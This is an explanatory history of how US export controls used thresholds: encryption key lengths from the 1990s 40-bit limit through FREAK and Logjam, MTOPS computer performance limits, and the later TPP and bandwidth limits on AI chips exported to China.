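A key is a string of ones and zeros, called bits. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie et al., 1996) compares it to the combination of a safe. If the lock is well made, a burglar has to try one combination after another. One bit allows two keys, and each additional bit doubles the number. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys and 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many 56-bit keys. A computer that could try all the 40-bit keys in an hour would need about seven and a half years to try all the 56-bit keys. On average, it would find the right key halfway through the search.

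Encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than with a 40-bit key. The computing power available for a given price doubled about every 18 months, and each doubling let attackers on the same budget break keys one bit longer, but a programmer could add dozens of bits at once.

These figures apply to symmetric encryption, in which both sides use the same key. Public-key encryption lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret. Its best-known form, RSA, relies on the difficulty of factoring, or finding the two large prime numbers multiplied to make the public key. Factoring is much faster than trying every possible key, so RSA keys must be much longer than symmetric keys. In *New RSA number factored*, Cook estimates that an 862-bit RSA key is about as secure as a 74-bit symmetric key.

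### The 40-bit limit

For most of the Cold War, the United States treated all encryption as a munition. Exporters needed a license for each customer, even if the customer could buy the same thing elsewhere. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes how the government then tried to separate military from civilian encryption by strength, much as it might classify guns by caliber. The distinction never worked well, because a bank that transfers a billion dollars needs the same protection as a general with a top-secret message. Diffie and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that wanted looser rules, but they explain the intelligence agencies' reasoning in detail.

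In 1992 the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, made a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Products that used either of two approved algorithms with keys of at most 40 bits would get streamlined export approval. A personal computer of the time could find such a key in about a month, so the NSA could read any particular message much sooner.

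Diffie and Landau think the 40-bit limit could hardly have pleased either side. It suited the NSA less well if many people encrypted their messages, because interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to determine whether a message is worth recording. Encryption marks a message as interesting when few messages are encrypted, but when many are, even weak encryption overwhelms the system.

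### How the limit moved

| Date | Longest key for easier export | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40 bits | An approved algorithm |
| 1997 | 56 bits | A promise to develop key recovery |
| September 1998 | 56 bits | No key recovery promise |
| January 2000 | No general limit | Usually a one-time review |

Key recovery is a system that lets someone other than the user, such as an agency with a court order, obtain the key. The government first tried this in 1993 with Clipper, an 80-bit system that stored copies of the keys with federal agencies, but it found few buyers. In late 1996, the government offered to let companies export products that used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), its own 56-bit standard since 1977, for two years if they promised to build key recovery into future products. The government dropped that condition in September 1998, before the two years were over.

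The United States also wanted other countries to adopt a limit. In 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export control regime for conventional arms and dual-use goods, agreed not to control mass-market encryption with keys of up to 64 bits. The agreement implied that members would control longer keys. Digital Data Security Limited, which sold an encryption toolkit from New Zealand, pointed out that an older exemption had covered all mass-market and public-domain software. Diffie and Landau call the agreement a coup for the Clinton administration, although members kept discretion over how to apply it.

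European governments became more interested in strong encryption after reports that the United States was intercepting commercial communications. On January 14, 2000, new American rules made key length a minor consideration. Retail products needed only a one-time review, which was supposed to take 30 days. For other products, the rules depended mainly on whether the customer was a government. The European Union ended most encryption controls among its members and close partners that June, and the United States matched the change in July.

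### Breaking the permitted keys

In July 1995 a programmer named Hal Finney challenged people online to decrypt a recorded session from the export version of the Netscape web browser, which was protected by a 40-bit key. A team in Britain, Australia and Sweden found the key first. Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found it two hours later. His search took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers that he could use for free.

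Doligez wrote in the mailing-list thread *Re: SSL challenge -- broken !* (1995) that the export version was supposed to be easy for governments to break but strong enough to resist amateurs, and that it failed to resist amateurs. John Pettitt replied that nobody would tie up 120 workstations to steal one credit card number when there were hundreds of cheaper ways to get one. He was right about credit cards, and Doligez had broken only one session, so the next would have taken another eight days. But people were also starting to use browsers for bank accounts, and the cost of an attack was falling fast. An American student later repeated the attack for $584 in computing time. In January 1997, Goldberg announced in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* that he had broken a different 40-bit challenge in under three and a half hours.

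Blaze and colleagues estimated how long various attackers would need on average, at late 1995 prices:

| Equipment | 40-bit key | 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 of off-the-shelf chips | 12 minutes | 1.5 years |
| $300,000 of off-the-shelf chips | 24 seconds | 19 days |
| $300,000 of custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| $10 million of custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |

Seven experts recommended keys of at least 75 bits for information that needed protection right away. For information that had to stay secret for 20 years, they added about 14 bits to allow for faster computers and rounded the result to 90. According to IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996), the Business Software Alliance, a software industry group, hired the experts, who apparently produced their report at a one-day meeting in Chicago.

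By these estimates, a 56-bit limit would have done what Doligez described in 1996 conditions, stopping most amateurs without stopping governments. A hobbyist with a single $400 chip needed five hours to break a 40-bit key and would have needed about 37 years to break a 56-bit one. A government with $10 million would have needed only six minutes for the 56-bit key. However, a 56-bit limit would not have protected a company from a rival with $300,000 to spend, and the limit would have had to keep rising.

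American officials maintained that breaking DES would take months on networks of computers worth millions of dollars. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a machine to prove them wrong. It cost less than $250,000, and on July 15, 1998, it found a 56-bit key after 56 hours. The previous record was 39 days, set by tens of thousands of computers linked over the internet. Whitfield Diffie, an inventor of public-key encryption, noted that a collaboration of that size was no use for attacking real secrets because nobody could hide it, but a spy or a criminal could run a machine like EFF's unnoticed.

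EFF was somewhat lucky. At 88 billion keys per second, its machine would have needed about nine and a half days to try every key, or nearly five on average. That average is more than 30 times as long as Blaze and colleagues had estimated for $300,000 of custom chips. Their estimate was too favorable to the attacker, but the official position was still wrong, since five days is far too short to protect a business plan. In January 1999, EFF and volunteers around the world broke another 56-bit key in under 23 hours (EFF 1999).

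### Why the limits collapsed

Faster computers made the specific limits outdated but did not force the government to abandon key length as a metric. It could have kept the permitted keys equally hard to break by raising the limit about one bit every 18 months, from 40 bits in 1992 to about 45 in 2000. But customers wanted keys that were harder to break than before. By 1998 they expected 128 bits, and since long keys cost no more than short ones, sellers had no good argument for offering less.

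Foreign companies were willing to supply stronger products. EFF cited a count of 281 foreign products that used DES in late 1997, when an American company could freely export DES only by promising to work on key recovery. The typical American computer company made more than half of its sales abroad. It could sell a weaker version there, but this was expensive, and foreign customers would know they were getting an inferior product.

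Even that separation was incomplete, because a product is much harder to control when a single leaked copy can supply everyone. Netscape made a 40-bit browser for export and a 128-bit one for Americans. Packt, a technical publisher, describes how people copied the stronger version to European websites or wrote tools to switch on the 128-bit encryption already present in the weaker one. Debian, a free operating system, kept its encryption software on download sites outside the United States.

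People could also get around the limits by publishing source code in print. In the early 1990s Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP, an email encryption program with keys far above the export limit. A grand jury investigated for more than a year and then dropped the case without explanation. MIT Press published the program's source code in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not challenge it. EFF likewise published the design of its DES machine only on paper, and COSIC's *EFF DES Cracker Source Code* explains that a Belgian university group took on the job of scanning it. Because the rule restricted the electronic file but not a book with the same contents, its main effect was to add a few days of scanning.

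Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, argued in court that the restriction on electronic code violated his right to free speech. He won in a district court and again on appeal in 1999. The case was probably not the main reason the United States relaxed its rules, although Sandy Harris, whom Trei (2014) quotes in *On 40-bit encryption*, thinks it was. The appeals court withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and then the new export rules made the case moot. The government never had to obey a final ruling, though it may have wanted to avoid a defeat in the Supreme Court.

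Commercial pressure explains the timing better. In 1996 a National Research Council panel, most of whose members had security clearances, concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Congress began considering bills to loosen the controls that year, and by 1999 one of them had passed all five committees with jurisdiction. On September 16, 1999, Vice President Al Gore, who needed Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign, announced that the administration would make similar changes itself, which let it keep the power to change the rules again. The administration's arguments may also have lost it support. It had justified controls by pointing to terrorists and drug dealers, which led to proposals that suited the police more than the NSA. Diffie and Landau write that the intelligence agencies then defended the controls less vigorously.

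The original 40-bit limit looks harm-based because it depended on what the NSA could break. The later revisions, like those to the computer speed limits of the same years, came mostly because buyers could get stronger encryption elsewhere. The limits could not have lasted long once the government began considering foreign availability, because they controlled mathematics that any competent programmer could use.

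### FREAK and Logjam

Export-grade encryption was still a security problem in 2015. When a browser connects securely to a website, the two first agree on which kind of encryption to use. In the 1990s, programmers included weak options for foreign users, with RSA keys of at most 512 bits, and many servers still supported these options long after the law stopped requiring them.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, short for "Factoring RSA Export Keys". An attacker who controlled part of the network, such as a public Wi-Fi connection, could alter the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server would reply with a 512-bit key. The browser should have rejected this key because it had not requested one, but several major browsers had a bug that made them accept it. The attacker could then factor the key for about $100 in rented computing, and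 read or change the traffic between browser and server. Many servers used the same temporary key until they restarted, so factoring one key could expose many connections.

Logjam, announced that May, exploited a weakness in the protocol itself rather than a bug in the browser. It downgraded connections that relied on Diffie-Hellman, another public-key method, to 512 bits. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of calculations for that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

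Both attacks required the attacker to be on the network between the victim and the website. Part of the blame belongs to programmers who had left obsolete options in place for 15 years, but those options existed only because of export rules. Because repealing a limit does not remove the products built to comply with it, rules meant to weaken encryption for foreigners also put Americans at risk in 2015.

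### The limits that remain

American export law still contains key-length thresholds. According to BIS's *Key Length*, the main encryption entry on the Commerce Control List covers symmetric keys over 56 bits, RSA keys over 512 bits, and keys over 112 bits for elliptic curves, a newer public-key method. A 2001 edition of the *Commerce Control List* has the same three thresholds.

The 512-bit figure was already obsolete then, since researchers had first factored a number of that size in 1999. McPherrin (2026), in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, describes using a desktop computer to break, in 32 hours, a 512-bit key that Netscape had trusted in 1999 to certify websites. In September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude to factor an 896-bit number. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*,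 reports that this was the second record in 16 days. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, lists the two factors, so anyone can multiply them to check. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) puts the computation at about 30 years on a single graphics processor, done in 10 days by using up to 2,048 of them. It estimates that a 1,024-bit key would take about 30 times as much computation.

Current products use RSA keys of at least 2,048 bits, which *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) describes as still secure. Practically every serious encryption product therefore exceeds the thresholds, which no longer separate strong encryption from weak. Other parts of the rules determine how products are treated. BIS limits the main entry largely to products for information security, networking or computing. Mass-market products such as phones and browsers qualify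 for much lighter treatment, and a license exception covers most of the rest, in some cases after a review.

The government has little reason to update the limits. Raising the RSA limit to 1,024 bits would exempt hardly any products that people still want, while raising it above 2,048 would end the remaining reviews and the controls on sales to foreign governments. The old limits are mostly workable for exporters because the exceptions are so broad. But a company that relies on key length alone to stay out of the main entry still has to use keys that a desktop computer can break in a day or two.

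## Computer performance limits before AI chips

In the 1990s the US government limited exports of computers by speed, much as it limited exports of encryption by key length. From 1991 to 2006 it measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters generally needed a license to send a computer rated above the limit to a country the government distrusted. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so officials had to keep raising the limit, which by 2002 was almost a thousand times its level at the start of 1994.

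### Why the United States controlled fast computers

Fast computers help with designing nuclear weapons, breaking codes and tracking submarines. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) points out that a country that has already tested nuclear weapons can use simulations to reduce or eliminate further tests, and so hide its progress. But fast computers are more useful for improving a nuclear arsenal than for starting one, because the designers of the first atomic bombs worked with slide rules, and such simulations need data from real tests, which few countries have.

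Controlling these machines was fairly easy at first. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, explains that early supercomputers were large and rare, and that customers needed prolonged help from the manufacturer, which made secret purchases difficult. Japanese companies began to compete with American ones in the early 1980s, and in 1984 the two governments agreed to control exports jointly. They used a list of the ten or so fastest models until 1991, when they replaced it with a threshold of 195 MTOPS. A buyer of a computer at or above that level might have to accept round-the-clock surveillance, restricted access or software that recorded what the machine did.

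Within two years, some desktop workstations had passed 195 MTOPS. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee challenged him to lift the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it. The United States proposed raising it to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would accept only 1,500, which became the threshold in February 1994.

### How to calculate MTOPS

The metric's full name was composite theoretical performance. *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS), sets out the calculation in three steps.

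The first step is to find how many additions or multiplications a processor can perform per second, using whichever operation is faster. A processor that takes 0.01 microseconds per operation can perform 100 million per second.

The second step adjusts for word length, which is the number of bits in each number the processor handles. The exporter multiplies the rate by

L = 1/3 + (word length ÷ 96).

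L is 1 for 64-bit numbers, so this processor rates 100 MTOPS. L is 2/3 for 32-bit numbers, so if the processor can perform 200 million 32-bit operations per second, it rates 133 MTOPS. The rule uses the higher result.

The third step combines the ratings of the processors in one machine. Processors lose time exchanging data, so each one after the first counts for less than its full rating. If they have separate memories and fast connections, the 2nd to the 32nd each count for 75 percent of their rating, the 33rd to the 64th for 60 percent, the 65th to the 256th for 45 percent, and any others for 30 percent. A machine with 100 processors of 100 MTOPS each therefore rates 100 + (31 × 75) + (32 × 60) + (36 × 45) = 5,965 MTOPS.

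This aggregation rule applied only within a single machine. Exporters did not add up computers connected only by a local network, so 100 office desktops of 100 MTOPS each counted as 100 separate computers. Without that exclusion, the rule would have treated the computers in many ordinary offices as a supercomputer. The exclusion became a serious gap once people learned to make networked computers work together on one problem.

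### The Stanford study's upper and lower bounds

In 1995 the Departments of Commerce and Defense sponsored a study at Stanford University to give the limit a firmer basis. In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) argued that the controls make sense only if some important military uses require fast computers, some hostile countries have the skills to pursue those uses, and governments can keep the computers from those countries.

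Under the third premise, the lower bound for the threshold is the rating of the most powerful computer that governments cannot control or of the best one that countries of concern already have, whichever is higher. Governments plainly cannot control a personal computer that dozens of companies sell by the million. Whether they can control a larger model depends on its size, the number sold, and how many manufacturers and dealers sell it. Goodman and colleagues assumed that these larger models escaped control about two years after they went on sale. They put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

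The first premise sets an upper bound on the threshold. The researchers asked engineers and military users for the least powerful computer that could usefully do each job. The designers of the F-22 fighter had used a computer of only 958 MTOPS, so no workable limit could keep another country from doing similar calculations. But one group of research uses, including the development of underwater sound sensors, started at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another group, including weather forecasting for military operations, started at about 10,000. A threshold just under 7,000 would have controlled the computers needed for both groups.

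The lower bound rises as faster computers reach the mass market, while the computing needed for a particular calculation stays the same or falls as programmers find better methods. The computing needed for each military use therefore tends to fall below the lower bound eventually. New and more demanding uses may take its place. If none does, no threshold is justified, because any limit that governments can enforce is too high to prevent anything important. Goodman and colleagues thought a workable range still existed in 1995 but might not last, and they recommended recalculating both bounds at least once a year.

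The method sets the lower bound by availability and the upper bound by harm, combining the two ways of deriving a threshold. Its figures were rough because the researchers had only about three months. If computers became uncontrollable after one year instead of two, a limit of 5,000 to 7,000 MTOPS would already have been going out of date in 1996. The estimates of military needs came from Americans, and scientists with poorer equipment may have found ways to do the same work on slower computers. Even so, the study found that uncontrollable computers were already fast enough for essentially all the basic work in nuclear weapons design and codebreaking, the original reasons for the controls.

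### The country tiers

In January 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Tier 1 was mainly Western Europe, Japan and other close allies, which could buy any computer without a license. Tier 2 covered most of Latin America and Africa and much of Asia. Tier 3 had 50 countries that the government considered a greater risk, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Military buyers in Tier 3 initially had a lower performance limit than civilian buyers. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy essentially no computers.

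| Announced | Tier 2 limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3 limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 (no tiers yet) | 195 (no tiers yet) |
| February 1994 | 1,500 (no tiers yet) | 1,500 (no tiers yet) |
| October 1995 | 10,000 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 civilian, 12,500 military |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 |
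| January 2001 | none (merged into Tier 1) | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | none | 190,000 |

The civilian limit of 7,000 in the 1996 rules matched the Stanford study's upper bound. The military limit of 2,000 was well below the study's lower bound, so by the study's reasoning the government could not expect to enforce it. The government could still use the limit to examine sales to known military buyers more closely.

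Some military buyers obtained American computers without permission. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory acquired 16 IBM computers by evading the license requirement. A Chinese military institute bought a Sun Microsystems computer from a dealer in Hong Kong, and it went back to the United States in 1997 after American officials discovered it. That November, Congress tightened the rules through the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998.

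### The 1998 defense act

The act required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a license. The president could raise the notification level, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. Moving a country out of Tier 3 took 120 days.

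The 1999 revision shows that this schedule fitted the computer market badly. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*, desktop computers with Intel's Pentium III rated about 1,300 MTOPS that summer, and Intel expected to release chips of more than 5,000 MTOPS the next year. One of those chips would exceed the old military limit of 2,000 by itself. If each processor after the first counted for 75 percent, a machine with two Pentium IIIs rated 2,275 MTOPS, also over the military limit, and one with eight rated 8,125, over the civilian limit of 7,000. Hundreds of thousands of small and medium-sized businesses were expected to buy machines with several such processors.

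On July 1, 1999, President Clinton announced new limits of 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers and 12,300 for civilian ones. In *Export Controls*, GAO testimony to the Senate, Johnson (2000) explained that officials had based these limits on the four- and eight-processor Pentium machines they expected to be on the market in July 2000. The limits fit a chip of about 2,000 MTOPS, since a machine with four such chips would rate 6,500 and one with eight would rate 12,500.

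The civilian limit took effect at once, but the military limit had to wait for Congress and took effect on January 23, 2000. Two chips of 5,000 MTOPS would rate 8,750 together, so the new military limit was likely to be too low within months. The administration announced the next increase nine days after the limit took effect. The same thing kept happening to the notification level:

| New notification level (MTOPS) | Announced | In force | Next level announced |
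|---|---|---|---|
| 6,500 | July 1, 1999 | January 23, 2000 | February 1, 2000 |
| 12,500 | February 1, 2000 | August 14, 2000 | August 3, 2000 |
| 28,000 | August 3, 2000 | February 26, 2001 | January 10, 2001 |
| 85,000 | January 10, 2001 | March 20, 2001 | January 2, 2002 |

Two of these levels had not yet taken effect when the administration announced their replacements. Congress cut the waiting period from 180 to 60 days in October 2000, so the last level took effect after a shorter wait.

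The administration was also responsible for some of the delay. It had postponed the 1999 revision for months to avoid partisan attacks, since a House committee under Christopher Cox was about to report on China's use of American technology. John Podesta, the White House chief of staff, wanted a system that accounted for how impossible it was to control chips sold in the hundreds of thousands each month. The Defense Department refused to let the limits rise automatically. Automatic increases would have kept the limits current, but officials would no longer have had to ask before each increase what a hostile military could do with the faster machines.

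### GAO's criticisms

The 1998 act required the president's report to cover the availability of comparable computers abroad, all potential military uses of the computers, and the effect of those uses on national security. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) found that the August 2000 report mentioned only 22 of 172 known military uses for computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. A 1998 follow-up to the Stanford study had identified all 172, and 47 of them were for computers between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range the government was about to release to civilian buyers in Tier 3.

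Industry forecast that eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS would be widely available in early 2001, so officials set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000. They were updating the Stanford study's lower bound and largely ignoring its upper one. The president's 1999 report acknowledged that some military uses in the newly released range, such as developing sensors for hunting submarines, would have justified controls if the computers had not been so widely available.

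Johnson objected that neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", so GAO could not check whether a particular computer qualified. The argument from foreign availability was also partly circular, because the government cited the spread of chips it had decided not to control as a reason to release the computers that contained them. Most of the supply came from American companies, whose overseas subsidiaries had to follow American export rules, but civilian buyers in China and Russia could import processors of up to 3,500 MTOPS without a license and assemble larger machines themselves. The government probably had little choice about the chips, though, given how many Intel was selling.

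Clusters were a more fundamental problem. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that work together on one problem over a network. Since the controls applied to individual machines, every computer in a cluster could be legal to export without a license. GAO reported that people had used readily available parts to build clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the Tier 3 limit, and that a research center in India already had a cluster. A Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysis warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security".

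A cluster could not do everything a supercomputer could. Officials at Los Alamos told GAO that building a cluster was easier than running it, because without the manufacturer's software operators had to do much of the work by hand. Goodman and colleagues had estimated that clusters or networks could handle about two-thirds of the military research programs they examined. Clusters did poorly when processors had to exchange data constantly, and they could be too bulky for a ship or an aircraft. A limit on individual machines could therefore still obstruct some military work, but the MTOPS figure did not indicate which.

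GAO also criticized the metric for depending heavily on a processor's clock rate. Two machines with the same rating could differ in performance by a factor of two, partly because the rating gave too little weight to how quickly they moved data. GAO recommended that a panel of experts assess the alternatives, but did not conclude that the government should abandon computer controls. The Commerce and Defense departments replied that they were already studying similar questions, but provided no evidence of such a study when GAO asked.

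### The argument for looser limits

Computer companies wanted looser limits because they were losing sales. Johnston describes how they lobbied during the 1992 campaign and Clinton's first year in office, when a Sun Microsystems executive complained that Taiwanese and Korean manufacturers were taking market share from American ones. By 1999 the companies had support from both parties. Little more than a month after his committee published its report, even Cox spoke of the need to help the industry.

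Supporters of decontrol also argued that strict export limits could harm American security. The military increasingly bought commercial technology, and manufacturers paid for research out of their sales. If export rules shifted foreign sales to competitors, those competitors could spend more on research and eventually overtake American companies. At a hearing published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *High Performance Computer Export Controls* (2001), Senator Robert Bennett added that France, Japan, Germany and China were making chips as powerful as some that the United States had tried to control. In his view, American companies would lose harmless sales under a strict limit, while China would use its own chips for dangerous work.

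Fred Thompson, the committee's chairman, replied that Tier 3 countries accounted for less than 10 percent of American high-performance computer sales abroad, and that the government approved more than 90 percent of license applications for computers above 85,000 MTOPS. If he was right, the controls cost the industry less than it claimed, at least then. Bennett's argument was stronger for mass-market chips, which nobody could realistically track, than for the largest machines, a market American companies dominated.

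The notification rule was a reasonable compromise between these positions. Between February 1998 and September 2000, exporters sent more than 3,700 notices. Officials required license applications in 204 cases and did not approve 165 of them, sometimes because of concerns about the buyer. Commerce and Defense officials thought such a small share showed that the notices were not useful. But the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) estimated that each notice took 15 minutes to prepare, so the government was learning about possible military buyers with little work for exporters. From March 2001 the notification level was the same as the licensing level, and officials no longer had advance warning of sales below the limit.

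Clinton said in January 2001 that he favored ending the hardware controls, but he kept them because the 1998 act required them. In 2002 the Bush administration raised the Tier 3 limit to 190,000 MTOPS, about the rating of a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's computer provisions.

### Replacing the metric

In April 2006 the United States stopped using MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) explained that the old metric rated clusters of cheap processors as equal to vector supercomputers, even though the supercomputers were much more valuable for some military work. A vector processor applies one instruction to a series of numbers, whereas a scalar processor traditionally handles one operation at a time.

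Word length had become another source of error. By then, cheap processors could perform many operations at once on short numbers, mainly for video and sound. MTOPS counted these operations, which overstated some processors' usefulness for scientific work by up to a factor of two.

The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more:

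APP = (0.9 × V) + (0.3 × N).

V is the combined peak speed of a computer's vector processors and N is that of its other processors, both in trillions of operations per second. The weighted total is expressed in weighted teraflops (WT). Officials chose the weights after comparing how vector and non-vector machines performed on a standard benchmark and a range of applications. They described the 0.3 weight as a rough approximation.

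Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed on the new limit, 0.75 WT, in December 2005. A vector computer reached it at 0.83 trillion operations per second, and a computer with ordinary processors at 2.5 trillion. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that the limit took account of China's clusters, some of which were among the 500 fastest computers in the world. The bureau had largely given up on controlling clusters of ordinary processors to concentrate on specialized machines, which fewer companies made and sold.

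Officials had considered simpler and more elaborate alternatives, from counting processors to measuring how fast a machine moved data. They rejected these because the terms were hard to define or the calculation needed more confidential data from manufacturers. The new formula was easier to calculate than the old one, but it was only a proxy for military usefulness, and its weights depended on the computer designs of the time.

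When officials changed the metric, they also had to convert smaller limits elsewhere in the regulations. For some, they found a chip with the old rating, calculated its new one and rounded up. A limit of 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386, became 0.00001 WT. In the rules on processing licenses, they also found a figure of 500 MTOPS that had been repeatedly overlooked in earlier revisions.

The main limit has been 70 WT since March 14, 2023, more than 90 times the 2006 figure. A computer with ordinary processors can perform about 233 trillion operations per second without exceeding it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) gives commercial reasons for raising the limit from 29 WT. Large servers were approaching the old limit, and banks, hospitals and other customers wanted more of them. Wassenaar members expected the new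 limit to leave room for a few years' growth.

The 1998 act still requires the government to report to Congress 60 days before raising the limit, but most of the delay now comes before the report is sent. Wassenaar members agreed on 70 WT in December 2021, but the Commerce Department did not send its report until January 2023. Members had agreed on an earlier increase in December 2009, and that report reached Congress only in February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

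Adjusted peak performance still excludes arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits. In 2006, counting such arithmetic mostly overstated the performance of cheap processors, but AI chips now use it for much of their computation, so the rules for those chips use a different metric.

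## AI chip performance thresholds

The chips used to train and run large AI models evolved from graphics processors, and they do most of their arithmetic on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The United States has limited exports of the best ones to China since October 2022 and has revised the limits several times. At first, Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, responded to each revision by bringing out a chip that fell just below the new limits.

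### The 2022 limits and the A800

BIS published the first limits on October 7, 2022. According to the accounting firm KPMG, the rule cited the government's long study of how advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment were helping China modernize its military. A chip needed a license for export to China if its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processed, was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. This interconnect speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips lose time if they have to wait for each other's results.

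The stated harm was military, but the thresholds closely match the specifications of Nvidia's A100, then the company's most widely used AI chip. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying 312 by the bit length of 16 gives 4,992. Its interconnect speed is exactly 600 GB/s.

About a month later Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers, an A100 with its interconnect cut to 400 GB/s. The H800, a version of the newer H100, had the same interconnect speed but more than three times the rule's threshold for processing speed. Nvidia could export both chips without a license, because the rule required one only for chips that reached the thresholds for both processing and interconnect speed. Engineers could work around much of the limitation of the slower interconnect. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, with software that let the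 chips keep calculating while they exchanged data.

The 2022 rule also covered parts for supercomputers in China. It defined a supercomputer as a machine that performs at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic meters). The volume limit determined which racks of equipment counted as one machine, which the MTOPS rules had not specified for clusters.

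### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect condition and gave the processing metric a name, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length.

The exporter counts each multiplication and addition separately, and uses the bit length that gives the highest result. Nvidia's H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but more memory, performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. It performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second, which gives the same TPP. The rule excludes the doubled speeds that Nvidia advertises for calculations in which the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros.

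If the rule limited only TPP, a company could replace one large chip with four small ones, each below 4,800, and the buyer could connect them. The 2023 rule therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, counting only the parts made with advanced transistors. BIS applied its strictest controls to any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. If each of the four small chips had a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 200 square millimeters, its density would be 10 and the strictest controls would apply. Lighter controls began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

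A designer can lower a chip's performance density by making the chip bigger, but bigger chips cost more to manufacture. The density limit could not stop buyers from combining weaker chips, but it made those chips more expensive for the computing power they provided.

The A800 and H800 were now over the limit regardless of their interconnect speed, though the A800 exceeded it only narrowly. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, with a TPP of about 5,300, was also over the limit. Nvidia soon sold a version in China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

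### The H20 and memory bandwidth

Nvidia's next data center chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. It used the same large piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimeters, with much of the processing capacity disabled. Dividing the TPP by that area gives a density of about 2.9, just under the 3.2 threshold.

| Chip | TPP | Interconnect | Memory bandwidth |
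|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s |

Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 limits covered memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, and the H20 had more of it than the H100. High bandwidth helps most when a finished model is answering questions. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and for each one the chip has to read the whole model from memory. If the model takes up 70 gigabytes, the H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds to read it and about half a millisecond for the arithmetic. The H100 does the arithmetic much faster but needs 21 milliseconds to read the model, so it is slower overall. The H100 is faster when answering many users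 at once, because one reading of the model then serves all of them, and it is far better for training.

In April 2025 the U.S. government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The new limit on memory bandwidth was reportedly 1,400 GB/s, and Nvidia's next design for China, the RTX 6000D, reportedly had 1,398 GB/s.

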